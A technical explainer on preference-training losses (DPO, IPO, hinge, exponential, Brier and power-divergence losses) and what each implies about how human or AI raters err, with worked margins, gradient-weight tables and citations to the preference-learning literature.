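# What preference losses assume about annotator error

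## Preference labels, margins and the ways raters go wrong

Preference training is a stage in building a language model where the model learns from comparisons between answers. A rater, usually a paid worker and sometimes another AI model, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Training then adjusts the model to favour responses like the marked ones. Developers use this method for qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify, such as what makes a story engaging. A formula called a loss function drives the adjustment by assigning each comparison a penalty based on how badly the model fits it. Raters make mistakes and disagree with each other, so any choice of formula involves an assumption about which comparisons to trust.

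### From two responses to one number

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response the rater preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which one language model writes both responses and human labellers choose between them. Public datasets often mix models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 pairs, drew on 17 models and took the two responses to each prompt from different ones. Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no midpoint for a tie. The team kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. Pairs that came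 out at zero stayed in the release, but the team did not train on them. These steps removed a good deal of the disagreement between raters before any loss function was applied.

The older way to learn from such pairs uses a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The margin, written h, is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. It is positive when the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label, and negative when it reverses them. The loss depends only on h and is usually −log σ(h), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The trained reward model then replaces the raters in a reinforcement learning stage, which pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses and penalises it for drifting far from a fixed reference copy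 of itself. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. Its starting point is that the reinforcement-learning stage has a known best solution, in which the probability of a response equals its reference probability multiplied by e^(score/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model to the reference. Solve that equation for the score and the score becomes β times the log of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction. With A the preferred response, B the rejected one, π the model being trained and π₀ the reference,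 the margin is

h = β · [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ]

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set β to 0.05 in their standard DPO runs. At that value, a margin of 1 requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios, so training has multiplied the odds of A over B by about 485 million. Small changes to each token (the word fragments in which a language model writes) can produce this large change in the odds. If A is 200 tokens long, making each token about 10% likelier is enough.

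Both methods apply a loss to a margin. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats them both as binary classification, where the task is to predict which of two responses is labelled as preferred. The logistic formula is then one option among many, and a developer can replace it with another function of h without changing anything else.

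### The Bradley-Terry model

The logistic formula assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model, a rater prefers A to B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). That probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and 95% when A scores 3 points higher. With a gap of 1, about 27 out of 100 labels therefore go against the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

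A rater's choice can be modeled by assuming that each response has a true worth to the rater, that each judgment adds random noise to that worth, and that the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The model therefore already includes a kind of rater error. The 27 dissenting labels are the expected result of noisy judgment, even if no rater was careless or dishonest.

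Labels alone also don't determine the size of the true gap. As Khorasani and colleagues note, multiplying the true gap and the size of the disturbance by the same factor leaves every percentage unchanged. A 73% split may come from a small difference that raters judge carefully or from a large one that they judge badly.

### Four sources of a "wrong" label

Near-ties, where two responses are about equally good, are the most common source of inconsistent labels. A rater who has to pick one might pick the other a week later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, and they kept their original choice less often when they had first called it "slightly better" than when they had called it "much better". *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that, across pairs of models, raters who can declare ties do so more often when the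 models are close in quality. Both findings fit the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts that most disagreement occurs where the gap in quality is small.

A rater may also have had no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that somebody who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak but real preference, and that training on it is defensible. They distinguish this from what survey researchers call a non-attitude, where the person has no opinion and answers only because the task requires it. A single label does not show whether the rater had a weak preference or none.

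Slips are different, because they can hit any pair. A tired rater clicks the wrong button, or misreads the instructions, and it makes no difference that one response was plainly better. Christiano and colleagues ran into this when they trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, which contractors typically judged in three to five seconds. They reasoned that people have a constant chance of error that does not shrink to zero as the gap grows, and so they replaced the plain Bradley-Terry probability with one that assumes a 10% chance of a purely random answer. Half of all random answers land on the right side by luck, which makes this equivalent to a flip rate ε of 5%, where ε is the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the rater's true preference. The effect on the predicted probability of the observed label is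 easy to compute:

| Margin h | Bradley-Terry | With a 5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| −1 | 26.9% | 29.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% |

The two columns barely differ in the middle rows, but they differ by a factor of eight in the top row. Allowing for slips hardly changes what a label means on a close pair. It matters much more when a label contradicts a large score gap, because plain Bradley-Terry treats such a label as nearly impossible, while a model that allows for slips treats it as a routine mistake.

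A third source is systematic bias, where raters favour some feature of a response other than its quality. Length is the best-documented case. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature measured, after controlling for the prompt, the source model and the position on screen. The survey did not ask participants whether they cared about length. AI raters also favour longer answers. For one set of medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings. Raters may also favour responses from a particular model. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which some datasets use as the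 rater, is known to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it.

Calling raters' preference for longer answers a bias requires some confidence about what quality is. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had raters re-judge pairs after reversing which response was longer, but concluded that the test still could not isolate length bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) assumes that bias can be separated from the target preference and models the observed preference as a mixture. A label follows the target preference with probability 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + …), and follows one of several biased preferences, such as "the longer one wins", with probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and so on.

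Bias is harder to deal with than slips because hiring more raters does not average it away if they all share it, and because a model can learn it. For example, a model can learn a bias based on length because the length of a response can be determined from its text. If the bias is common enough, the model's scores will reflect it, and the labels that conflict with those scores will be the ones from raters who resisted the bias.

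Finally, raters may want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgments behind two datasets and attributed most disagreements to the prompt or to personal taste. One example prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another prompt reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response describes the database software, and the other plays along by printing a command prompt. A rater could prefer either response in each pair without making an error.

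Ghafouri and colleagues note that two raters may also be answering different questions, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A better questionnaire would address that, whereas a real difference in values might call for models that adapt to the user. Neither case has a single correct label that a better loss function could recover, so "wrong" here can only mean "not what most people chose".

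### Two meanings of "confident"

Papers on preference losses often describe pairs as confident, which can mean either that raters nearly all agree or that the model has a large margin at that point in training. Under the Bradley-Terry model, perfectly learned scores would give a margin of 3 where 95% of raters agree and 0 where they split evenly, but training does not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues measured how heavily reward models favour whichever response they score higher. One large model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave that response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, and 0.76 on pairs that most raters had called a tie. The models they tested favoured the higher-scored response about as heavily where raters preferred opposite responses as where raters agreed.

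With one label per pair, a loss function can respond to the model's confidence but not to the raters'. Suppose that a hundred raters would split 60 to 40 on one pair and 99 to 1 on another, but only one rater labels each. For both pairs, the most likely label is that A is preferred to B. If the labels match and the model's margin is the same, the loss and the resulting correction are also the same. Khorasani and colleagues observe that preference datasets often hold only one comparison per prompt, and that DPO's loss ignores how strongly the rater felt. Using several raters does not help if the dataset reduces their labels to a majority vote, because a split of three to two then leaves the same label as five to none.

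The model can still learn indirectly how much raters agree, from the labels on similar pairs. If it cannot tell a hundred such pairs apart and their labels split 60 to 40, the standard loss is lowest when every pair gets a margin of log(60/40), or about 0.4, towards the majority side. But a large network that passes over the same data several times may learn each label separately, and its margins then grow regardless of how much raters would agree on each pair.

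Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference, not why people disagree, however many labels each pair has. A 50–50 split could come from raters who each choose at random, two camps with firm and opposite views, or indifferent raters who were forced to choose. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated judgments from the same rater, which show whether individuals are consistent, and an option to abstain, which reveals ties.

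A loss function has no information about why a pair is contradicted, meaning that the model disagrees with its label by a large margin. In DPO every margin normally starts at zero, because the model begins as a copy of the reference, so a large negative margin means that other pairs have taught the model something at odds with this label. DPO's logistic loss gives such a pair a large gradient weight, which is how strongly the pair affects the model's update. The weight is σ(−h), where h is the margin, so it rises from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.993 at a margin of −5. Rafailov and colleagues consider this a virtue because it gives the most weight to the pairs that the model orders most wrongly, and when they tried a version of the method without the weighting, the language model could degenerate. The weighting is right if the model has misunderstood what people want, but damaging if the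 rater clicked the wrong button. Other losses discount the label instead, giving the pair less weight as the contradiction grows, and some eventually give it none.

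## What the logistic, squared and hinge losses assume

A preference loss assigns penalties using a formula that has no term for raters. Converting margins into probabilities reveals what the loss assumes about raters. If training settles on a margin of 2 for some pair, the share of raters who should prefer the higher-scoring response depends on the loss. The tools for calculating that share come from an older subject, the scoring of forecasts.

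### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a forecaster says that a rater will prefer response A with probability q, and the rater then chooses. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on q and the rater's choice. The rule is proper if setting q to the true probability p minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other value of q also minimises it.

If a forecaster states probability q that the rater picks A, the logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −log q when the rater picks A and −log(1 − q) when the rater picks B. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p, so the rule is proper. Under a rule with a penalty of 1 − q when the rater picks A and q when the rater picks B, the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. If 70% of raters prefer A, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, and stating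 100% gives 0.30.

The statistician Leonard Savage characterised all the proper rules in 1971. For a fixed statement q, the expected penalty plotted against the true probability p is a straight line. The lowest expected penalty that any statement could achieve at each p forms a curve. He showed that a rule is proper exactly when this curve is concave (it bulges upwards) and the line for each q touches it at p = q. Choosing a proper rule therefore amounts to choosing a concave curve.

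Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, show that the expected penalty changes with q at the rate (q − p) · w(q), where w(q) is the curvature of the lowest-penalty curve at q. For the logarithmic rule, w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 50% and about 101 at q = 99%, so the rule is much more sensitive to errors near certainty than to errors near 50%. The Brier score, which squares the error, has the same curvature everywhere.

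### Links and gradient weights

A reward model or a DPO model produces a margin h, which can be any number, but a scoring rule takes a probability, so a link q(h) converts the margin into a probability. (Statisticians often use "link" for the reverse function, from probabilities to margins.) A proper scoring rule combined with a link is called a proper composite loss. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) gives the logistic loss as a common example, with σ(h) as the probability.

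The gradient weight, the size of the loss's derivative with respect to h, then splits into two factors:

gradient weight = (1 − q(h)) · ρ(h), where ρ(h) = w(q(h)) · q′(h)

The factor 1 − q(h) is the probability that the model gave to the opposite label, so it measures how surprising the observed label is. The factor ρ combines the curvature of the scoring rule, w, with the steepness of the link. For the logistic loss, w is 1/(q(1 − q)) and the steepness is q(1 − q), so ρ is 1 and the weight is just 1 − q(h), which is the σ(−h) in DPO's update.

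### The logistic loss and Gumbel noise

The Bradley-Terry formula is exact when the noise in raters' judgments of worth is Gumbel, and the proof is short. Let d be the worth of A minus the worth of B, and let the two noise terms be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The rater picks A when the noise on B is smaller than the noise on A plus d. Averaging over the noise on A gives

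P(A preferred) = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)) · exp(−e^(−x−d)) dx

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or σ(d). If judgments are independent, the probability of a dataset is the product of such terms. Its negative logarithm is the sum of −log σ(h) over all pairs, which is the logistic loss. Minimising that loss finds the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable, provided the noise is Gumbel and has the same spread for every rater and pair.

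Under this model, a rater reverses the true order half the time when d = 0, once in 56 judgments when d = 4, and once in about 3,000 when d = 8, so errors are common near ties and rare on clear pairs. At d = 8, a 5% error rate would be about 150 times the rate the logistic loss assumes.

The assumed noise distribution determines how much a contradicted label affects the gradient. Normal noise has thinner tails than Gumbel noise, so a large reversal is even less probable. The likelihood loss for normal noise is −log Φ(h), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and h is measured in standard deviations of the difference in noise. Its gradient weight is 4.2 at h = −4 and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the contradiction. The logistic weight never exceeds 1, so the logistic loss is fairly tolerant of contradicted labels compared with other likelihood losses.

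### Three ways to read a loss as a noise model

Three losses besides the logistic loss are useful test cases. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − h), comes from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and is used by a preference method called SLiC. The squared loss, (h − c)² for some positive target c, is used by identity preference optimization (IPO), which *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed as an alternative to DPO. The exponential loss, e^(−h), comes from the classification algorithm AdaBoost. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) listed it among losses that no preference method had yet adopted.

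**Likelihood.** The strictest reading takes exp(−ℓ(h)) as the probability of the observed label and exp(−ℓ(−h)) as the probability of the opposite one. These are the only two outcomes, so they must add up to 1 at every margin:

exp(−ℓ(h)) + exp(−ℓ(−h)) = 1

The logistic loss passes the test that exp(−loss) sums to 1 over the two possible labels, because σ(h) + σ(−h) = 1. The squared, hinge and exponential losses fail. With c = 1, the squared loss gives totals of 0.74 at h = 0, 1.02 at h = 1 and 0.02 at h = 3. Adding a constant to the loss cannot make every total 1, because the totals vary with h. The squared loss is a true likelihood for a different kind of data, in which raters report by how much A beats B, with normally distributed error, and every rater reports exactly c.

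**Expected minimiser.** A looser reading asks where training would leave the margin. Suppose a share p of raters prefer A and the model can set the margin for this pair freely. The average loss is p · ℓ(h) + (1 − p) · ℓ(−h). Setting its derivative to zero and solving for p gives

p = ℓ′(−h) / (ℓ′(h) + ℓ′(−h))

The right-hand side is the link. Reid and Williamson prove that it is the only consistent link for a differentiable margin loss, so converting margins to probabilities with any other function gives wrong probabilities. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) also concludes that the minimiser determines the link, but doesn't require the loss to be differentiable. The formula gives σ(h) for the logistic loss, σ(2h) for the exponential loss and ½(1 + h/c) for the squared loss.

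The hinge loss has no usable link. Between −1 and 1 its average is 1 + h(1 − 2p), a straight line in h, so the best margin is 1 whenever p is above one half and −1 whenever it is below. A 51% majority and a 99% majority therefore get the same margin. Nishimori and colleagues accordingly say that the logistic, squared and exponential losses can recover preference probabilities and the hinge loss cannot. They also prove that ranking the responses correctly is enough for some purposes. If the learned scores put responses in the same order as the true scores, the resulting language model has a higher average true score than the reference model.

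**Normalised penalty.** Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, needed a probability for every loss, because their method estimates how reliable each rater is. They give each of the two possible labels a weight of exp(−loss) and divide by the total:

p = σ(ℓ(−h) − ℓ(h))

This always gives a valid probability, and for DPO it gives the Bradley-Terry formula. For IPO, the two penalties differ by (h + c)² − (h − c)² = 4ch, so the induced probability is σ(4ch).

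| Loss | Formula | Literal likelihood? | Link from the expected minimiser | Normalised penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−h)) | Yes | σ(h) | σ(h) |
| Exponential | e^(−h) | No | σ(2h) | σ(e^h − e^(−h)) |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − h) | No | None: majority only | σ(2h) for h between −1 and 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | (h − c)² | No | ½(1 + h/c) | σ(4ch) |

The three readings agree only for the logistic loss. For the squared loss with c = 1, a margin of 0.6 means that 80% of raters prefer A under the expected-minimiser reading, and 92% under the normalised-penalty reading.

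Multiplying a loss by a constant changes the normalised probability but not the margins that minimise the loss, which is one reason to trust the minimiser. IPO, for example, appears in two forms. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use (r − 1/(2τ))², where τ is the strength of the pull towards the reference model and r is the unscaled difference between the two log-ratios. Tang and colleagues use (βr − 1)², which is the same loss up to a constant factor when β = 2τ. At τ = 0.1 and r = 3, the minimiser implies a probability of 80% under both forms. The normalised penalty implies 92% under the version from Tang and colleagues and almost exactly 100% under the original.

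Cao and colleagues acknowledge that for losses that are not likelihoods, the induced probability can differ from the original training objective. The change is considerable for IPO, because their method trains on the logarithm of the induced probability. This replaces the squared loss with −log σ(4ch), a logistic loss on a rescaled margin. The normalised penalty is best seen as a way to build a new loss from an old one, and we have to use the old loss's minimiser to work out what that loss assumes about raters.

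### What a linear link means for raters

The squared loss assumes that the share of raters preferring A rises linearly with the score gap h, reaching 100% at h = c and exceeding it beyond that. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds rise linearly and the share never reaches 100%. With one isolated pair and plenty of raters, the two losses are equally accurate. If 80% prefer A, the logistic loss is minimized at a score gap of 1.39 and the squared loss at 0.6c, and both convert back to 80% under their respective assumptions.

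The logistic and squared losses imply different preference rates when responses appear in several pairs, because score gaps add up. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds, 4 to 1 times 4 to 1, and predicts that 94% prefer A to C. The linear link adds the two 30-point margins above 50% and predicts 110%. No set of scores can satisfy a linear link on data like these, so minimizing the squared loss gives only an approximate fit.

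Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that the best compromise sets the margin between two responses to the difference between their average win rates against responses drawn from the dataset's own source, divided by τ. For example, if three responses A, B and C are equally common, and 80% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 90% prefer A to C, their average win rates are 73%, 50% and 27%, counting a response against itself as half a win. The linear link converts the fitted margins back to 73% preferring A to B and 97% preferring A to C. The logistic loss gives 78% and 92%, which are closer to the actual 80% and 90%.

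This definition needs no assumption about how raters choose, which is IPO's main theoretical attraction. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adds that it allows for non-transitive preferences, such as a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. However, IPO gives each response a single score, which cannot represent a cycle. If each response in the cycle beats the next 80% of the time, every response has an average win rate of 50% and every margin is zero. The logistic loss gives the same result for the same reason.

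### How hard each pair pulls

The next table gives the gradient weights at five margins. Multiplying a whole loss by a constant mostly acts like changing the learning rate, so the last column, which compares a contradicted pair with an undecided one, is a better guide to what each loss assumes about raters than the raw values are.

| Loss | h = −4 | h = −1 | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 | Weight at −4 ÷ weight at 0 |
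|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Exponential | 54.6 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 55 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared, c = 1 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6, downwards | 5 |

If a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair to which the model gives a margin h of −4, the exponential loss gives that pair as much weight as 55 undecided pairs. The logistic loss gives it as much weight as two. The hinge loss gives equal weight to every pair with a margin below 1, however strongly the model contradicts the label, and no weight to pairs above 1. The exponential, logistic, hinge and squared losses are all convex, so the weight never shrinks as h falls. None of them can therefore reduce a pair's weight when an extreme contradiction suggests that the label is wrong.

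Like the logistic loss, the squared loss weights a label by how unexpected it is, but the two losses convert margins into expectations differently. The squared loss's weight of 2(c − h) equals 4c times the surprise, 1 − q, when the linear link supplies q. Under the logistic link, a label that contradicts a margin of 4 has a surprise of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The surprise can exceed 1 under the linear link, so the squared loss puts no upper limit on the weight of a bad label.

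The linear link also explains the last entry in the squared row. A margin above c corresponds to a preference of more than 100%, which no group of raters can have, so the loss pulls the margin back down. At h = 4 the downward pull is 6, as strong as the upward pull on a pair at h = −2. The pair at 4 may be one that the model has correctly learned is very clear, yet it can disturb training as much as a pair that the model gets wrong. Tang and colleagues list a truncated version, max(0, 1 − h)², which removes the downward pull without changing the rest of the loss.

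### Why one label per pair drives margins upwards

Most preference datasets record a single label per pair, so the observed share of raters preferring the winner is always 100%. The logistic link reaches 100% only at an infinite margin. The weight σ(−h) is positive at every finite h, so a larger margin always lowers the loss on that pair. The margin grows more slowly as it gets larger, because the weight at a large margin is about e^(−h). With a constant learning rate and no opposing pairs, each further unit of margin takes roughly 2.7 times as many updates as the one before.

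Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe how this affects DPO. If 80% of people prefer A but the few labels collected all favour A, the model that fits the labels best gives B a probability of zero. This holds for any setting of τ, so the penalty meant to keep the model near the reference stops working when the labels all agree. This happens even though the labels correctly report the majority preference, because the loss treats a single label as proof that everyone prefers A.

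*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* traces the problem to DPO's objective. Under Bradley-Terry, both DPO and ordinary RLHF maximise the average log-odds of being preferred, minus the penalty for leaving the reference. Log-odds grow without limit as the win rate approaches 100%, and raising a response's win rate from 99% to 99.33% adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO replaces the average log-odds with the average win rate, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

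The fixed target follows from this change. In the population version of the loss, the unscaled difference in log-ratios r should match 1/τ when the rater picks the first response and 0 when the rater picks the second. Each labelled pair can be read in either order, and swapping the order reverses the sign of r. Adding the two readings gives (r − 1/τ)² + r², which equals 2(r − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant. The sum is smallest at r = 1/(2τ), the midpoint between 0 and 1/τ. With τ = 0.1 this target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 148 and then stops.

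That stopping point doesn't account for the reference model's initial preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO trains the model toward the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. Suppose the reference gives B about 3,000 times the probability of A, a log-ratio of −8. If the constant is 5, a model that meets the target exactly has a loss of zero but still gives B about 20 times the probability of A. The developer has to choose a constant large enough to reverse the reference's worst mistakes.

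Ordinary RLHF seems less prone to runaway margins than DPO, even though its reward model uses the same logistic loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute this to developers regularising the reward model, which keeps its scores from reaching the infinite values that would fit the labels perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. Stopping training early can provide some of it, and so can conflicting labels on similar pairs when the model generalises across them.

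### Generalized preference optimization

Tang and colleagues group these methods into one family, generalized preference optimization. Any convex function f that slopes downwards at zero gives a loss in this family when applied to DPO's margin. A logistic f gives DPO, a squared f gives IPO, and a hinge f gives the main part of SLiC. Because f slopes downwards at zero, training starts by moving the margin towards the label.

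Their most useful result here concerns small margins. Every DPO run starts at h = 0, and near zero a smooth loss looks like its quadratic approximation. For the logistic loss this is

log(1 + e^(−h)) ≈ log 2 − h/2 + h²/8

which is ⅛(h − 2)² plus a constant. Early in training, then, DPO behaves like IPO with a target of 2. The approximation gives weights of 0.75 at h = −1 and 0.25 at h = 1, against true values of 0.73 and 0.27. At h = −4 it gives 1.5 against a true 0.98, and at h = 4 it pulls downwards while the logistic loss still pushes up. What the two losses assume about rater error therefore makes little difference while margins stay between about −1 and 1.

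The same calculation shows why each loss needs its own β. The ratio of second to first derivative at zero sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. This ratio is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for IPO with a target of 1, so the logistic loss needs a larger β to hold the model equally close. Once Tang and colleagues had tuned β for each loss, the variants performed similarly. They also note that real preferences are almost never unanimous, and that losses which keep pushing margins up behave reasonably well in that case.

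### Can any loss go with any model of choice?

The link from the expected minimiser ties each loss to one model of raters. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that losses and rater models can be paired much more freely. They connect Savage's theory of proper losses with the theory of human choice, a branch of economics and psychology that derives choice probabilities from axioms about consistent behaviour. Under their axioms, the probability of choosing A over B is F(u(A) − u(B)), where u is a utility and F is any increasing function with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. Bradley-Terry is a special case. The sum can be below 1 because raters may abstain. If F(0) = 0.4, for instance, a fifth of raters decline to choose between equally good responses.

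In their main theorem, they prove that a strictly proper scoring rule links any strictly increasing loss to any strictly increasing choice function. They write losses as functions of the negative margin, so "increasing" means that the penalty grows as the margin contradicts the annotator's choice more strongly. They conclude that a developer does not need a particular model of human choice to justify a loss.

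The theorem of Zhou and colleagues is compatible with Reid and Williamson's proof that each margin loss has only one consistent link. A scoring rule has two halves, the penalty when the rater picks A and the penalty when the rater picks B. A margin loss fixes both halves as mirror images of each other. In the theorem of Zhou and colleagues, the given loss is only one half, and properness determines the other, which need not be its mirror image.

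When a developer applies one loss formula to every label, that formula determines the link between score differences and choice probabilities, whatever choice model the accompanying paper describes. The exponential loss is an example. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B, and let p be the probability that the rater picks A. Suppose the loss is e^d when the rater picks B. This is consistent with plain Bradley-Terry, p = σ(d), if the loss is −d when the rater picks A. But preference training puts the winner first in every pair and applies the same formula to all of them, so the loss when the rater picks A is e^(−d). The minimiser then satisfies p = σ(2d).

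The theorem still allows non-convex losses, including ones that discount extreme contradictions. It requires the loss to fall steadily as the margin rises, which rules out IPO's squared loss because that loss rises again past its target. Zhou and colleagues list a related proper loss, whose linear link they clip at 0% and 100%. This loss is flat beyond the target and becomes a straight line for strongly contradicted pairs, so the weight of those pairs stops growing.

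A toy experiment compared small Gemma 2 models trained with the exponential loss and with three modified versions of it that level off when the contradiction becomes large. Against the model trained with the exponential loss, the model whose loss had the highest ceiling on the penalty won 45% of comparisons, the one with the middle ceiling won 55%, and the one with the lowest won 53%. Each figure comes from only two runs, so this is weak evidence that levelling off helps.

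### Losses that share a link

Two losses can make the same assumption about raters and still behave differently. The exponential loss e^(−h/2), for example, has the same link as the logistic loss, σ(h). Reid and Williamson show that the amount by which any proper composite loss's penalty exceeds its minimum is a Bregman divergence between the true probability p and the implied probability q(h). This divergence is a kind of distance, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. Minimizing either of two strictly proper losses with the same link therefore gives the same margins, if the model can set every margin freely and has unlimited labels.

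Wrong labels alone do not make the two losses give different results. A constant flip rate shifts the share of raters who appear to prefer A, and both losses converge on the same shifted share. Their results differ when the model lacks the capacity to fit every share or has too few labels to estimate it, because the model must then make errors somewhere and the gradient weights determine where.

Suppose that 90% of pairs have a true gap of 1 and 10% have a true gap of 8, that raters follow Bradley-Terry, and that the model can adjust only one number, θ, which multiplies every true gap. With clean labels, the logistic and exponential losses both give the correct value, θ = 1. Flipping 5% of the labels at random lowers θ to 0.69 under the logistic loss and 0.48 under the exponential. On the pairs with a gap of 1, the true share of raters preferring A is 73%, but the logistic model predicts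 67% and the exponential model predicts 62%. Most of this error comes from flipped labels on the pairs with a gap of 8. Shrinking every margin reduces the loss on those labels, and the exponential loss shrinks the margins further because it penalizes labels that contradict a large margin much more heavily.

Switching from the exponential to the logistic loss reduces the harm from misclassification noise but doesn't remove it. Reid and Williamson prove that every convex proper loss is vulnerable to such noise, so switching to another one wouldn't remove the harm either.

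## The Brier score and power-divergence losses

"Squared loss" can mean two things in preference training. IPO squares an error in the margin, with the penalty (h − c)². The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, squares an error in the probability. With the logistic link, the model gives the observed label a probability of q = σ(h). A perfect forecast would give it 1, so the penalty is (1 − q)². Brier's version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which only doubles the penalty.

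The two losses differ most on contradicted pairs. IPO's gradient weight, 2(c − h), grows without limit as h falls. For the Brier score,

gradient weight = 2q(1 − q)²

The magnitude of the Brier loss's gradient with respect to h is 0.25 at h = 0, peaks at 0.30 near h = −0.7 and drops to 0.035 at h = −4. A pair therefore influences the model most when the model mildly disagrees with its label, and very little when the model disagrees strongly. Statisticians call such a loss redescending.

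The Brier weight vanishes because the logistic curve is flat at its ends. Moving a margin from −8 to −7 raises the probability of the observed label only from 0.03% to 0.09%, so the squared error barely changes. The curvature of the logarithmic rule cancels this flatness in the logistic loss, but the Brier score's constant curvature does not. The weight must also approach zero because it is the slope of a penalty that cannot exceed 1.

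Both losses are proper and share the logistic link, so both assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. They differ in how they handle labels that don't fit this model.

### From the log score to the Brier score

The logistic loss and the Brier score belong to one family. Ayanendranath Basu, Ian Harris, Nils Hjort and M. C. Jones introduced it in 1998 as the density power divergence, a way to fit a probability distribution to data that contain outliers. Their method weights each observation by a power, γ, of the probability that the model gives it, so observations that the model finds nearly impossible count for little. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2018), in *Affine Invariant Divergences associated with Composite Scores and its Applications*, give the matching scoring rule. For a label with two possible values it becomes

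ℓ(h) = q^(1+γ) + (1 − q)^(1+γ) − ((1 + γ)/γ) · q^γ

At γ = 1 the loss simplifies to 2(1 − q)² − 1, which is the two-outcome Brier score minus a constant. As γ approaches zero, q^γ approaches 1 + γ log q, and the loss becomes −log q minus a constant, which is the logistic loss.

To get the gradient weight, differentiate with respect to q and multiply by the steepness of the link, q(1 − q):

gradient weight = (1 + γ) · [(1 − q)² q^γ + q(1 − q)^(1+γ)]

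At γ = 0, this weight is 1 − q, the same as for the logistic loss. For any γ above zero, both terms contain a positive power of q and vanish as q goes to zero, so every loss in the family except the logistic redescends. When γ is small, the weight falls slowly. At γ = 0.5, a pair at h = −4 still has 42% of the weight of an undecided pair, compared with 14% for the Brier score.

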